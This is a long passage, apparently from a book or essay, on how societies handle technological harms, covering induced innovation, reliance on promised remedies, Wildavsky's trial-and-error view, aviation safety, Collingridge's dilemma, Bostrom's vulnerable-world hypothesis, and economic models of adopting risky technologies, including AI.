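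In a 2016 study, Aghion and colleagues found direct evidence of the head start in the car industry. They compared companies that faced different fuel prices because they sold cars in different countries. Higher fuel prices led to more patents on electric and hybrid cars and fewer on petrol engines. Companies that had worked mainly on petrol engines also tended to continue doing so, as the model predicts.

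CFCs fit this account well. They were cheap and companies knew how to make them, so research on replacements stalled until the treaty eliminated their market. For new antibiotics, the main obstacle is the market size effect. In another study, Acemoglu and Joshua Linn found that companies developed more new drugs for age groups whose market was growing. New antibiotics have a small market because doctors deliberately hold them in reserve.

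### Harms that fall on outsiders

Hicks's theory, like Simon's, fails where a harm has no price. Imagine a factory whose smoke does $100 million of damage a year, of which $2 million falls on the factory's own property. A research project costing $10 million would halve the smoke. The owner would save $1 million a year and take ten years to recover the cost, even without interest. The neighbours would save $49 million a year. Counting everyone's savings, the project would pay for itself in about ten weeks, but the owner has no good reason to start it.

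The neighbours could pay for the research, but each would breathe the cleaner air whether or not he contributed. They would also have to know that the smoke was harming them, which took decades in the case of lead. Some victims cannot pay because they are children or not yet born. The inventor of a good filter also loses income if competitors copy it. Economists call these two problems market failures, one in pollution and one in knowledge, and both reduce research on remedies for harms like these.

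Wealth also affects which harms are fixed. Woodhouse and Sarewitz (2007), in *Science policies for reducing societal inequities*, suggested as a plausible hypothesis that new technical abilities tend to benefit the affluent and powerful most when a society is already unequal. Vaccines are an obvious exception. Leaded petrol is consistent with the hypothesis, since poor countries were mostly the last to stop selling it, long after rich countries had worked out how to replace it.

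If a tax or a lawsuit made the factory owner pay for all the damage, the $10 million project would save him $50 million a year, and he would start it right away. The government would not need to know how to build the filter. Governments can also directly fund research into protective technologies.

### Relying on a promised remedy

All this assumes that governments will act while they wait for a remedy. Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson argued in *Nature Climate Change* in 2020 that expecting one can weaken their action. They traced climate policy from the early 1990s through five phases, in which the goal was first to stabilise emissions, then to cut them by a percentage, limit the concentration of carbon dioxide, stay within a carbon budget and finally meet a temperature target. In each phase new technologies seemed to make the target reachable, from efficiency and nuclear power to carbon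 capture and the removal of carbon dioxide by burning crops and burying the gas. Few of these arrived on the expected scale. Governments and modellers then adopted a new way of stating the goal and new promises, rather than making up the shortfall with immediate cuts.

In 2009 the International Energy Agency called for 100 large carbon capture projects by 2020. In 2020 the Global CCS Institute, which promotes the technology, counted 26 in operation. By then, many scenarios for meeting climate targets assumed large amounts of carbon capture later in the century, which allowed higher emissions in the present.

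In *Technological change and climate scenarios*, Dorr (2016) criticised climate scenarios for paying too little attention to technological change, but accepted that complacency about large technical remedies was a legitimate concern. *The Hidden Risks of Energy Innovation*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes the appeal of such remedies. If clean energy becomes cheaper than fossil fuel, the argument goes, every country will want it and diplomats will no longer have to share out painful cuts. The article treats much of this argument as persuasive but says there is good reason to believe it is wrong.

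McLaren and Markusson's history cannot show what governments would have done without the promises. They may have wanted to delay anyway and used the promises as an excuse. Experiments on individuals have had mixed results, and they do not show how governments would respond. Christine Merk and colleagues told a group of Germans about a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying particles into the stratosphere, then let them spend real money on offsetting carbon emissions. Those who had heard of the proposal spent more than others, perhaps because it alarmed them. In an American survey by Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues, people who read about removing carbon dioxide from the air saw climate change as less of a threat and supported cuts in emissions a little less.

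Predictions that a technology will improve can also attract the investment that improves it, as Moore's forecast did for chips. Solar panels were still expensive in 2000, when a German law guaranteed a high price to anyone who sold solar power to the grid. Manufacturers, many of them Chinese, built factories to serve the new market, and between 2010 and 2023 the cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by about 90 per cent. German politicians would have had no reason to pass the law if they had refused to count on any technology that was not yet cheap.

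DuPont's 1986 statement was also a promise, and it made the Montreal Protocol easier to sign because governments could believe that people would keep their refrigerators. The signatories then set dates for cutting CFCs that applied whether or not substitutes were ready, so a chemical company that failed to deliver substitutes would have lost its market. By contrast, a power company that failed to build a carbon capture plant could usually keep burning coal.

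## Learning from mistakes, and harms that allow no second try

Companies sold CFCs for more than forty years before anyone knew that the gases could damage the ozone layer, and the correction came afterwards. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought this order of events was usually the best available. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that societies become safer by trying things, failing on a small scale and correcting the failures. He thought that people who demand proof of safety in advance give up what they would have learned from those failures.

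This is a defence of relying on later remedies, but it assumes that society will still be able to make the next attempt.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990) reviews Wildavsky's book and explains the two strategies he contrasted. Under anticipation, a central authority tries to predict dangers and prevent them. Under resilience, many people experiment independently, and society deals with dangers as they appear. Wildavsky accused regulators of wanting "trial without error", where nobody may introduce a technology until its problems are solved.

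He argued partly that nobody can be certain beforehand what a technology will do. He also held that safety and harm tend to come from the same things, so a ban that removes a danger can also remove a protection. Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political writers, gives his example of a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use. If a government bans it, manufacturers may replace it with one that people know much less about. He also argued that a whole system can stay stable only if its parts are allowed to take risks and fail, which he called the rule of sacrifice.

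Delaying a technology can also harm people, though nobody can name the victims. Suppose a new heater would prevent 100 deaths a year from fumes and cause 10 from burns. A regulator who holds it back for five years, until engineers understand the burns, prevents 50 deaths from burns but allows 500 from fumes. Wildavsky therefore wanted regulators to judge a technology by its net benefit instead of asking whether it did any harm.

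Wildavsky kept to this view after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted in March 1979. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* dated four days after the accident, he replied that accidents show that risk is part of life (Wildavsky, 1979). Later events partly supported him. The building had held most of the radioactive material, investigators identified what had gone wrong in the control room, and within a year American nuclear operators had set up a joint institute to share lessons from their mistakes.

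According to Short, Wildavsky's 1988 book did favour anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written that people also need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover" if the environment seems so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. The two tests conflict when a danger is both hard to predict and impossible to recover from, because the 1978 test then calls for anticipation and the 1988 test for resilience.

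Wildavsky noted that life had become safer while people kept introducing new hazards, and inferred that the new things must have done more good than harm. Short also thought this went too far, because many "new" hazards were old ones that scientists had only just discovered, and because governments had helped make life safer by monitoring public health. He complained that Wildavsky paid little attention to fairness, since the people who gain from an experiment are often not the ones who suffer from its errors.

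### Why flying became safer

Commercial flying is probably the best evidence for Wildavsky's method. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT measured the risk of death each time a passenger boards a plane anywhere in the world. The figures come from Fortune (2025) and MIT News:

| Period | One death per |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 boardings |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million boardings |
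| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million boardings |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million boardings |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million boardings |

Passengers in the latest period were about 39 times safer than those in the earliest, so the risk halved about every nine years. Barnett calls this "an aerial version of Moore's Law". At the latest rate, someone who took one flight a day could expect to fly for about 37,500 years before dying in an accident.

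As with chips, the trend depended on continual work. newmobility.news (2024) reports that Barnett mainly credits technical advances such as collision avoidance systems and sees no guarantee of further improvement.

Institutions helped turn accidents into such advances. In December 1974 a TWA jet descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a hill, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same ground. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had a system for telling TWA's. In 1976 the US government started a confidential reporting scheme. NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that can take away their licences.

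International rules state that the purpose of investigating an aircraft accident is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. Once investigators find a fault, regulators can order every owner of that type of aircraft to correct it by a fixed date. The lessons from one crash can then protect thousands of aircraft, much as the rule of sacrifice predicts.

However, aviation does not rely on trial and error alone. An airliner must pass years of tests before it carries a paying passenger. Its designers must show that each type of failure that would destroy the aircraft is expected less than about once in a billion flying hours. Wildavsky distrusted this sort of advance proof, so the safety record supports a combination of his two strategies.

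Learning from mistakes is also sometimes too slow. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, the US regulator told pilots what to do if the flight controls wrongly pushed the nose down, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second one crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later. The two accidents killed 346 people.

### What trial and error needs

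Learning from mistakes suits aviation because a crash, though terrible for the people on board, harms only a small part of society and is widely reported. Investigators can usually trace the cause from the wreckage and the flight recorders. One crash does not normally cause others, so the rest of the fleet can benefit from the lesson.

Wildavsky recommended backup systems for a similar reason, but they work only if a part can fail without its backup failing too. Suppose each of an aircraft's three hydraulic systems fails on one flight in a thousand. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on one flight in a billion. But if a single event disables all three on one flight in a million, the risk of losing them all is about a thousand times higher. In July 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa, and the fragments disabled all three of its hydraulic systems. More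 than 110 people died in the crash landing.

Some harms appear too late for anyone to correct the error easily. From the 1940s, American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women because they believed it prevented miscarriage. In 1971 researchers in Boston linked the drug to a rare vaginal cancer in girls and young women whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. By then doctors had been prescribing it for about thirty years, and it had reached millions of mothers and unborn children. Researchers found the connection because this cancer was almost unknown at that age. If the drug had slightly raised the rate of a common cancer instead, they might have missed the connection.

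Other harms stay hidden even though they happen every day. In 1999 the British Post Office began installing its Horizon accounting system in branches. Faults in the software made it look as if money was missing. The Post Office held branch managers liable for the shortfalls and told many of those who complained that nobody else had a problem. British courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences. A High Court judge did not rule until 2019 that the software could have caused the shortfalls. Trial and error should have exposed the faults quickly, since each failure was small and thousands of people used the system, but the Post Office treated complaints as evidence of crime.

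A global harm may leave nobody to learn from it. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares two calculations by American nuclear scientists. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether the heat of a nuclear explosion could start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, proved them right. Before the 1954 Castle Bravo test, scientists calculated that the bomb would release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, or 8 million at most. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, but the scientists could correct their error. If the earlier calculation had wrongly ruled out a self-sustaining reaction, nobody would have survived to correct it.

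### Collingridge's dilemma

A mistake that society survives may still be hard to undo. The British scholar David Collingridge (1980), in *The Social Control of Technology*, called this the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people could still change it easily, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains that in the meantime people and institutions adjust their behaviour to the technology, and groups with an interest in keeping it grow up around it.

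Leaded petrol was one of Collingridge's examples of an entrenched technology. Once car makers had designed engines that needed high-octane fuel, removing the lead meant changing engines and refineries together. Storing years as two digits became entrenched in a similar way, because each new program had to exchange dates with older ones.

But in both cases people knew about the danger early. They lacked a reason to act, and better forecasts would not have given them one.

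Late changes are sometimes easy. Early refrigerators had latches that a child could not open from the inside, and some children suffocated after hiding in abandoned refrigerators. According to USC Dornsife's *Erik van Der Vleuten talks about the unintended consequences of technology*, engineers replaced the latches with doors that push open, but only after a media outcry. Many homes already had refrigerators by then, but a manufacturer could change the latch without changing anything else. The dilemma is therefore worst when many other things depend on the harmful part.

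Like Wildavsky, Collingridge distrusted prediction, but he added that trials must be reversible. He recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply when they discover a mistake. Markets often work against reversibility, because a company tends to earn more when its customers cannot easily leave.

When molecular biologists learned to move genes between organisms in the 1970s, they first took precautions so that any error would probably stay small, and then learned by trial. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1986), a book about regulating technologies whose errors could be disastrous, includes gene-splicing among its cases. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments. From 1976, US government rules required secure laboratories for the riskier work, along with weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside them. Officials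 relaxed the rules as results came in and no harm appeared.

### An urn that may hold a black ball

Such care may not always be possible if invention is like drawing balls from an urn, a comparison Bostrom made and Deutsch disputed. So far people have drawn mostly white balls (beneficial inventions) and some grey ones (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would destroy its inventors, and nobody could put it back, because people cannot un-invent things. Bostrom writes that "we have just been lucky" to avoid one so far, and he does not think wisdom explains it.

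His main illustration is a thought experiment about nuclear weapons. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Suppose anyone could instead cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. The physicists who discovered this could try to keep it secret, but others would soon rediscover it. A government could ban glass, but pieces would lie around for years. Among billions of people, hundreds would probably be willing to destroy a city out of hatred, greed or delusion, and they would now be able to do it.

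Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and countries cannot reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

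Devastation could also come from people with ordinary motives. Two nuclear powers might each be tempted to strike first, fearing that whichever strikes second will lose everything. Or millions of people might each do a little damage that adds up to devastation, as carbon emissions could if the climate were several times more sensitive to them.

Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

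One objection is that inventors do not make discoveries at random, because they can choose what to work on. Researchers often cannot tell, though, what a line of work will lead to. Another objection, from Deutsch, is that knowledge protects people. Bostrom partly agrees, saying that a vulnerability can close when protection becomes affordable. But a protective invention helps only if it arrives before somebody uses the dangerous one.

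The urn metaphor also suggests that anyone who keeps drawing must eventually reach a black ball, which is true only if the urn contains one. Imagining glass-and-metal bombs cannot establish that it does, or provide evidence of how common black balls are, because such bombs are physically impossible. The thought experiment does show that people were protected by a fact of physics that they had not chosen and could not have changed.

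Critics also worry about Bostrom's remedies, which include far more preventive policing and, for some dangers, constant surveillance of everyone. A government with such powers could become a tyranny that nobody could remove. That is a serious argument against the surveillance, but the danger Bostrom wants to prevent could still be real.

### Why a clean record proves so little

The fact that no invention has ended civilisation in thousands of years does not refute Bostrom, because if one had, nobody would be here to discuss it. Cicero told a story about the same mistake. A friend showed Diagoras, a Greek with a reputation for atheism, the paintings that sailors had given to a temple after praying in a storm and surviving. Diagoras asked where he could see the sailors who had prayed and then drowned.

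An invention that ended humanity would leave no one to record it. If one civilisation ran a 1 per cent risk of destroying itself and another ran a 90 per cent risk, and both survived, historians in both would find no extinction in their records. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom called this kind of blind spot an "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

Philosophers disagree about how much we can learn from our survival. Some argue that a person is more likely to exist in a safe world than in a dangerous one, so our existence is some evidence that the risk was low. Others reply that we could not have observed anything else.

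Humans could in principle learn from the failures of civilisations on other planets, but astronomers have found no such civilisations. Nielsen (2023) begins his notes on Bostrom's paper with a passage from the astronomer Carl Sagan about this absence. Sagan wrote that people are tempted to conclude either that humans are among the first technical civilisations or that all such civilisations destroy themselves, but he thought such despair was premature.

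This selection effect applies only to harms that leave few or no observers. A disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity would leave billions of witnesses, so the fact that no invention has caused one is real evidence that such disasters are unlikely. But the record for the most dangerous inventions is short. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the probability of 81 years without one would be about 44 per cent (0.99 to the power of 81). A record this short cannot rule out an annual risk that would be very dangerous over several centuries. Near misses, such as false alarms of missile attacks, are more informative because people survive to study them.

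### The economics of waiting

If a new technology might do irreversible harm, people could adopt it slowly and watch for signs of trouble. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) worked out how slowly in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. The longer people go without a disaster, the more confident they become that none will happen.

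A sector should switch when

yearly gain > μ × λ × η × loss.

μ is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The loss is the present value of future damage from being stuck with the new technology, minus what that technology produces, plus the value of the old technology's lost output.

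In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, μ starts at 20 per cent, λ is 5 per cent and η is one half. The interest rate is 4 per cent, and the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. In the most dangerous sector, a disaster does damage worth five times the sector's output, for a net loss of four times output each year. Today's value of a loss that grows for ever is the initial annual loss divided by the interest rate minus the growth rate. If the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, the loss is 4 ÷ 0.014, or about 286 years' worth of output. At 3.8 per cent, it is 4 ÷ 0.002, or 2,000 years' worth.

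A faster-improving technology should spread more slowly when its potential damage is large. Its misuse grows along with its abilities, and a short delay sacrifices relatively little because most of the benefit lies far in the future. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent. The slower-growing technology reaches full adoption after about 40 years, and the faster-growing one after almost 60.

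Companies left to themselves would switch to the technology sooner, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low.

The numbers are only illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution. The figure of 2,000 depends on a gap of just 0.2 percentage points between the interest rate and the growth rate. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses, and faster growth becomes a reason to adopt the technology faster. The household in the model also lives forever, whereas a patient who dies in ten years gains nothing from a medicine that arrives in forty, which is the harm from delay that Andreessen complained about.

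The model also assumes that people learn about harms over time, however little they use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) called this "lab learning" and considered the opposite assumption, that people discover harms only by using the technology. In his model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that uses the technology.

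An example built on Gans's assumptions shows how much this matters. Using a technology everywhere brings $1 billion in each of two periods, but there is a 35 per cent chance that it also does $3 billion of damage in each. On average it loses $50 million a period, so a government that could learn nothing would refuse it. A government that values money in the second period at 90 per cent of money now, and stops or expands use according to what it learns, can expect these gains:

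| Choice in the first period | Use can stop later ($ million) | Use cannot stop later ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Use it everywhere | 535 | −95 |
| Use it in half the economy | 245 | 88 |
| Use it nowhere, but run a free laboratory test that finds the harm half the time | 270 | 270 |
| Refuse it altogether | 0 | 0 |

If people can stop using the technology, it is best to adopt it everywhere at once and learn from the results, even though the government expects to lose money at first. If they cannot stop, testing is best, and if no test exists, partial use is better than refusal. Gans similarly found that when adoption is irreversible, a government that is optimistic about the technology should slow down to learn, while a moderately pessimistic one may have reason to start using it.

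The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for things like medicines, which behave much the same once people use them. Such tests work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once everyone uses it.

However, Gans's model always includes a second period in which people can use what they learned in the first. That assumption is reasonable for the harms he was mainly considering, which have precedents, such as lost jobs, misinformation and weak cybersecurity. Learning about a harm would have no value if the harm destroyed the society that needed to learn from it.

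Like Collingridge, Gans worries that no alternative will be ready when a harm is discovered. His example is nuclear power, where military needs shaped the choice of reactor designs more than safety or efficiency did. He therefore suggests that governments fund several approaches to AI even if one dominates the market.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a compromise in which a regulator decides whether a new algorithm may go straight to the public or must first go through a limited trial. The regulator then uses the results of any trial to decide whether to release or withdraw the algorithm. They argue that a tax on harm would not work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. But a regulator can withdraw an algorithm only while the developer controls every copy, so a trial that lets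 outsiders download it would already be irreversible.

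## Economic models of the race between danger and safety

Acemoglu and Lensman model how quickly people should adopt one new technology. Other economists have studied whether faster technological progress overall makes civilisation more or less likely to survive. Some conclude that it usually makes survival more likely, even though new technologies are dangerous. If they are right, speeding up innovation could be the cautious policy.

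### Adding up risk over time

These models start from the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A catastrophe here means human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. With a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe each year. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe for a thousand years is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent.

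If the danger is present at every moment, the chance of surviving one year at a hazard rate of δ is e^(−δ), where e is about 2.718. To find the chance of surviving many years, we multiply these terms together, which adds up their exponents. The probability of survival is therefore

S = e^(−X).

X is the cumulative risk, the hazard rate added up over the whole period. It can be larger than 1 because it is not a probability. In the example, X is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so the chance of survival is e^(−1), or 37 per cent. After 5,000 years, X is 5 and the chance of survival is 0.7 per cent, and it continues to fall towards zero as time passes.

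Now suppose that the hazard rate starts at 0.1 per cent a year but halves every 50 years. Even over unlimited time, the total hazard is only 0.001 × 50 ÷ ln 2, or 0.072. The probability of surviving for ever is e^(−0.072), or about 93 per cent.

But a falling hazard rate does not always save civilisation. A rate of 1/(1,000 + t) after t years also starts at 0.1 per cent and falls every year. The probability of surviving to year t is 1,000/(1,000 + t), which is 50 per cent after 1,000 years, 10 per cent after 9,000 and eventually almost zero. Civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the rate falls fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite.

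### Less time in danger

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) presents the best-known argument that faster progress is safer. Philip Trammell is an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI employee who wrote a widely read essay on the race to build superintelligent AI.

They begin with state risk, the danger that accrues with time spent at a given level of technology. A world with nuclear weapons and no reliable protection runs some risk every year, even if nobody invents anything new. Suppose such a world faces a hazard rate of 0.2 per cent a year and needs a century to develop the protection. Its cumulative risk is 0.2, which gives it an 82 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. If all technology advanced twice as fast, the protection would arrive in 50 years, cumulative risk would fall to 0.1 and the chance would rise to 90 per cent.

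Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise this by adding up risk over levels of technology instead of years. The risk at each level is its hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there, and faster progress shortens that time. They argue that if the hazard rate never falls far enough, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed, and if it does fall far enough, going faster makes survival more likely. People living through faster progress may see the yearly danger rise and think the acceleration has made things worse, when it has only brought forward a danger they would have met anyway.

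In this model, stopping technological progress forever eventually leads to catastrophe, because any fixed hazard rate above zero adds up without limit. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the last century's nuclear standoffs again.

The argument is about whether a catastrophe ever happens, not when. Even if a catastrophe is certain whether progress is fast or slow, most people would much rather it came in 5,000 years than in 50. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that in some versions of their model, faster progress shortens civilisation's life expectancy.

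A pause is also different from stopping for ever. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog's commentary on the paper, claims that pausing "merely increases exposure time". At a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, a five-year pause adds 0.5 percentage points to cumulative risk. The pause is still worthwhile if people use it to reduce later risk by more than that.

### Why risk may rise and then fall

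Nothing so far gives a reason to expect advanced technology to be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner, an imaginary government that decides how much consumption to give up for safety. The hazard rate is

δ = constant × A^α × x^β.

A is the most that society could consume with its technology, and x is the share it consumes. Society gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky process or paying for disease monitoring. The exponent α measures how quickly danger grows with technology, and β measures how strongly these sacrifices reduce the danger.

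Actual consumption, C, is A times x, so the hazard rate also equals a constant times A^(α − β) × C^β. If β is larger than α, the hazard rate falls when a society keeps its consumption the same and puts all its growth into safety. The model assumes that β is larger, and therefore that a remedy is possible, which is the first condition for relying on innovation.

Whether a society will give up consumption to reduce risk depends on how much it values that consumption. A poor society needs more food and housing, so it accepts dangerous technologies that provide them. A rich society gains little from consuming more and has a more valuable future to protect. The parameter γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as a society gets richer. When γ is 1, a 1 per cent rise in income is worth the same to rich and poor. When γ is above 1, the same percentage rise is worth less to the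 rich. In the model, survival is possible only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they take to be a central estimate from research on growth.

The hazard rate then rises while society is poor and falls once it is rich enough to buy safety. This pattern is called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. Economists have suggested a similar pattern for pollution.

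The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. Technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and the hazard rate at first grows at the same pace, reaching 0.1 per cent today and peaking about 25 years from now. In the long run the hazard rate falls by 0.4 per cent a year, halving about every 173 years. The simulated probability of surviving from today onwards is about 65 per cent. A sudden jump of ten years' technological progress would raise that probability by about 0.7 percentage points.

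These figures are not forecasts, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the parameters to make today's hazard rate match an often-quoted figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change, and to make the peak come soon. They also admit that the simulation is unappealing in one respect, since society gives up nothing for safety until the hazard rate peaks. After that it gives up a growing share, and consumption eventually grows by only 0.8 per cent a year while technology keeps improving by 2 per cent.

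In the model, faster growth also helps before it arrives, because people who expect a richer future have more to lose and so spend more on safety.

### When each step is the danger

The argument changes if the danger comes from taking each new step in technology. This is transition risk, and Bostrom's urn is an example. Imagine ten experiments that each have a 1 per cent chance of destroying the world. Humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving all ten (0.99 to the power of 10), whether it does them in ten years or a hundred, and it can improve those odds only by skipping some of them.

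Popular accounts sometimes confuse the two kinds of risk. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please! based on the 2024 paper, argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty reduces exposure to danger. This is true of danger that accumulates over time. But if the danger comes from the steps themselves, taking all ten is just as dangerous in five years as in twenty, and perhaps more so if researchers have less time to learn from one step before starting the next.

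Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this with an exponent, ζ (zeta). If the yearly transition risk is proportional to the pace of progress raised to the power ζ, and the time taken is inversely proportional to the pace, then the total risk is proportional to the pace raised to the power ζ − 1. When ζ is 1, the pace doesn't affect the total risk. When ζ is 2, doubling the pace doubles the total risk.

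If a planner responds well to danger, faster progress can be safer than slower progress even when ζ is somewhat above 1. But this result depends on one safety measure protecting against many experiments at once. Testing sewage for new diseases does this, because it costs the same however many laboratories are handling dangerous germs, whereas every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their model of transition risk is "in no sense a thorough study".

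The real world probably has both kinds of risk. Suppose reaching a safe level of technology would take 100 years at today's pace, with a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year. Suppose also that the steps along the way carry a total transition risk of 0.025 at today's pace, and that ζ is 2.

| Pace of progress | Years taken | State risk | Transition risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 200 | 0.2 | 0.0125 | 81% |
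| Today's | 100 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 88% |
| Twice today's | 50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 90% |
| Four times today's | 25 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 88% |
| Eight times today's | 12.5 | 0.0125 | 0.2 | 81% |

The safest pace here is twice today's. If the state risk were only 0.01 per cent a year, the safest pace would be about 0.6 times today's, so in that case society should slow down.

The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth brings both more consumption and less cumulative risk. But the safest rate could be positive and still lower than the present one. Anyone who cites the paper against slowing down therefore also needs to show that current growth is below the safest rate, which means estimating both kinds of risk.

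### Protection that keeps its own timetable

The case for speed also assumes that protection accelerates along with danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it does not. Danger grows as (1 + t)^k, where t is time and a higher k means faster technological progress. Protection improves at a rate that does not depend on k, multiplying the danger by (1 + t)^(−2). The hazard rate is the product of the two, (1 + t)^(k − 2).

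Added up over unlimited time, this hazard rate comes to 1/(1 − k) if k is below 1, and to infinity if k is 1 or more. To get more realistic numbers, suppose that the hazard rate starts at 10 per cent per period, so that cumulative risk is 0.1/(1 − k):

| k | Cumulative risk | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 or more | Infinite | 0 |

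With k at 1.5, the hazard rate falls in every period, so each generation is safer than the one before. But the rate falls so slowly that catastrophe is still certain. A government that looked only at the trend in yearly risk would wrongly think it was on course to avoid catastrophe.

Protection often takes time that general technological progress does not shorten. Negotiating a treaty takes years even if computers get faster, and so does training enough inspectors. The year 2000 repairs needed agreement between companies that exchanged data, which faster computers did little to speed up. But some protection benefits directly from general progress. For example, cheaper DNA sequencing helps doctors identify a new virus sooner.

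### Whether the danger will pass

Many people who worry about extinction believe that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end if humanity survives it. The philosopher David Thorstad has objected that they usually assert this without much defence. Whether they are right affects how much good they can expect to do. If the hazard rate stays at 0.1 per cent a year for ever, civilisation will last another 1,000 years on average, and removing all danger for the next century would add only 100 years. If the danger will soon pass, surviving the century could secure an enormously long future.

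*Summary*, a forum post about one of Thorstad's papers, reports that he considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils. He objected that Aschenbrenner's original model made risk depend on consumption, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology, such as engineered viruses, which a society could build even if it consumed less.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model is robust to this criticism. It does answer the specific complaint, because its hazard rate rises directly with technology. But the rate later falls only because they assume that sacrifices for safety can outpace the danger (β larger than α), and they have no measurement of either number. The model therefore shows how a time of perils could end, but not that the current one will.

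Other critics objected that Aschenbrenner's 2020 version used a simple formula for the hazard rate, with fixed exponents for the output of consumer goods and safety goods. The exponents could change as technologies mature. A society can also switch to less dangerous products, as refrigerator makers did when they gave up CFCs. And risk may depend mainly on which inventions come first and how stable governments are, and the formula includes neither. Aschenbrenner himself found that an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable for some parameter values.

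The 2024 paper answers part of this objection by extending the results beyond one formula. However, it still describes all technology with a single number, so it cannot represent the order in which inventions arrive. The modest claim that richer people are willing to give up more for safety seems to hold despite the criticism, but how much safety they get in return is a separate question.

### A planner and a race

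Perhaps the most important assumption is that a planner exists. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that this assumption leaves out most of the problem. A world that followed the planner's reasoning would never have built nuclear arsenals. Countries pay for dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and becoming richer does not remove that fear.

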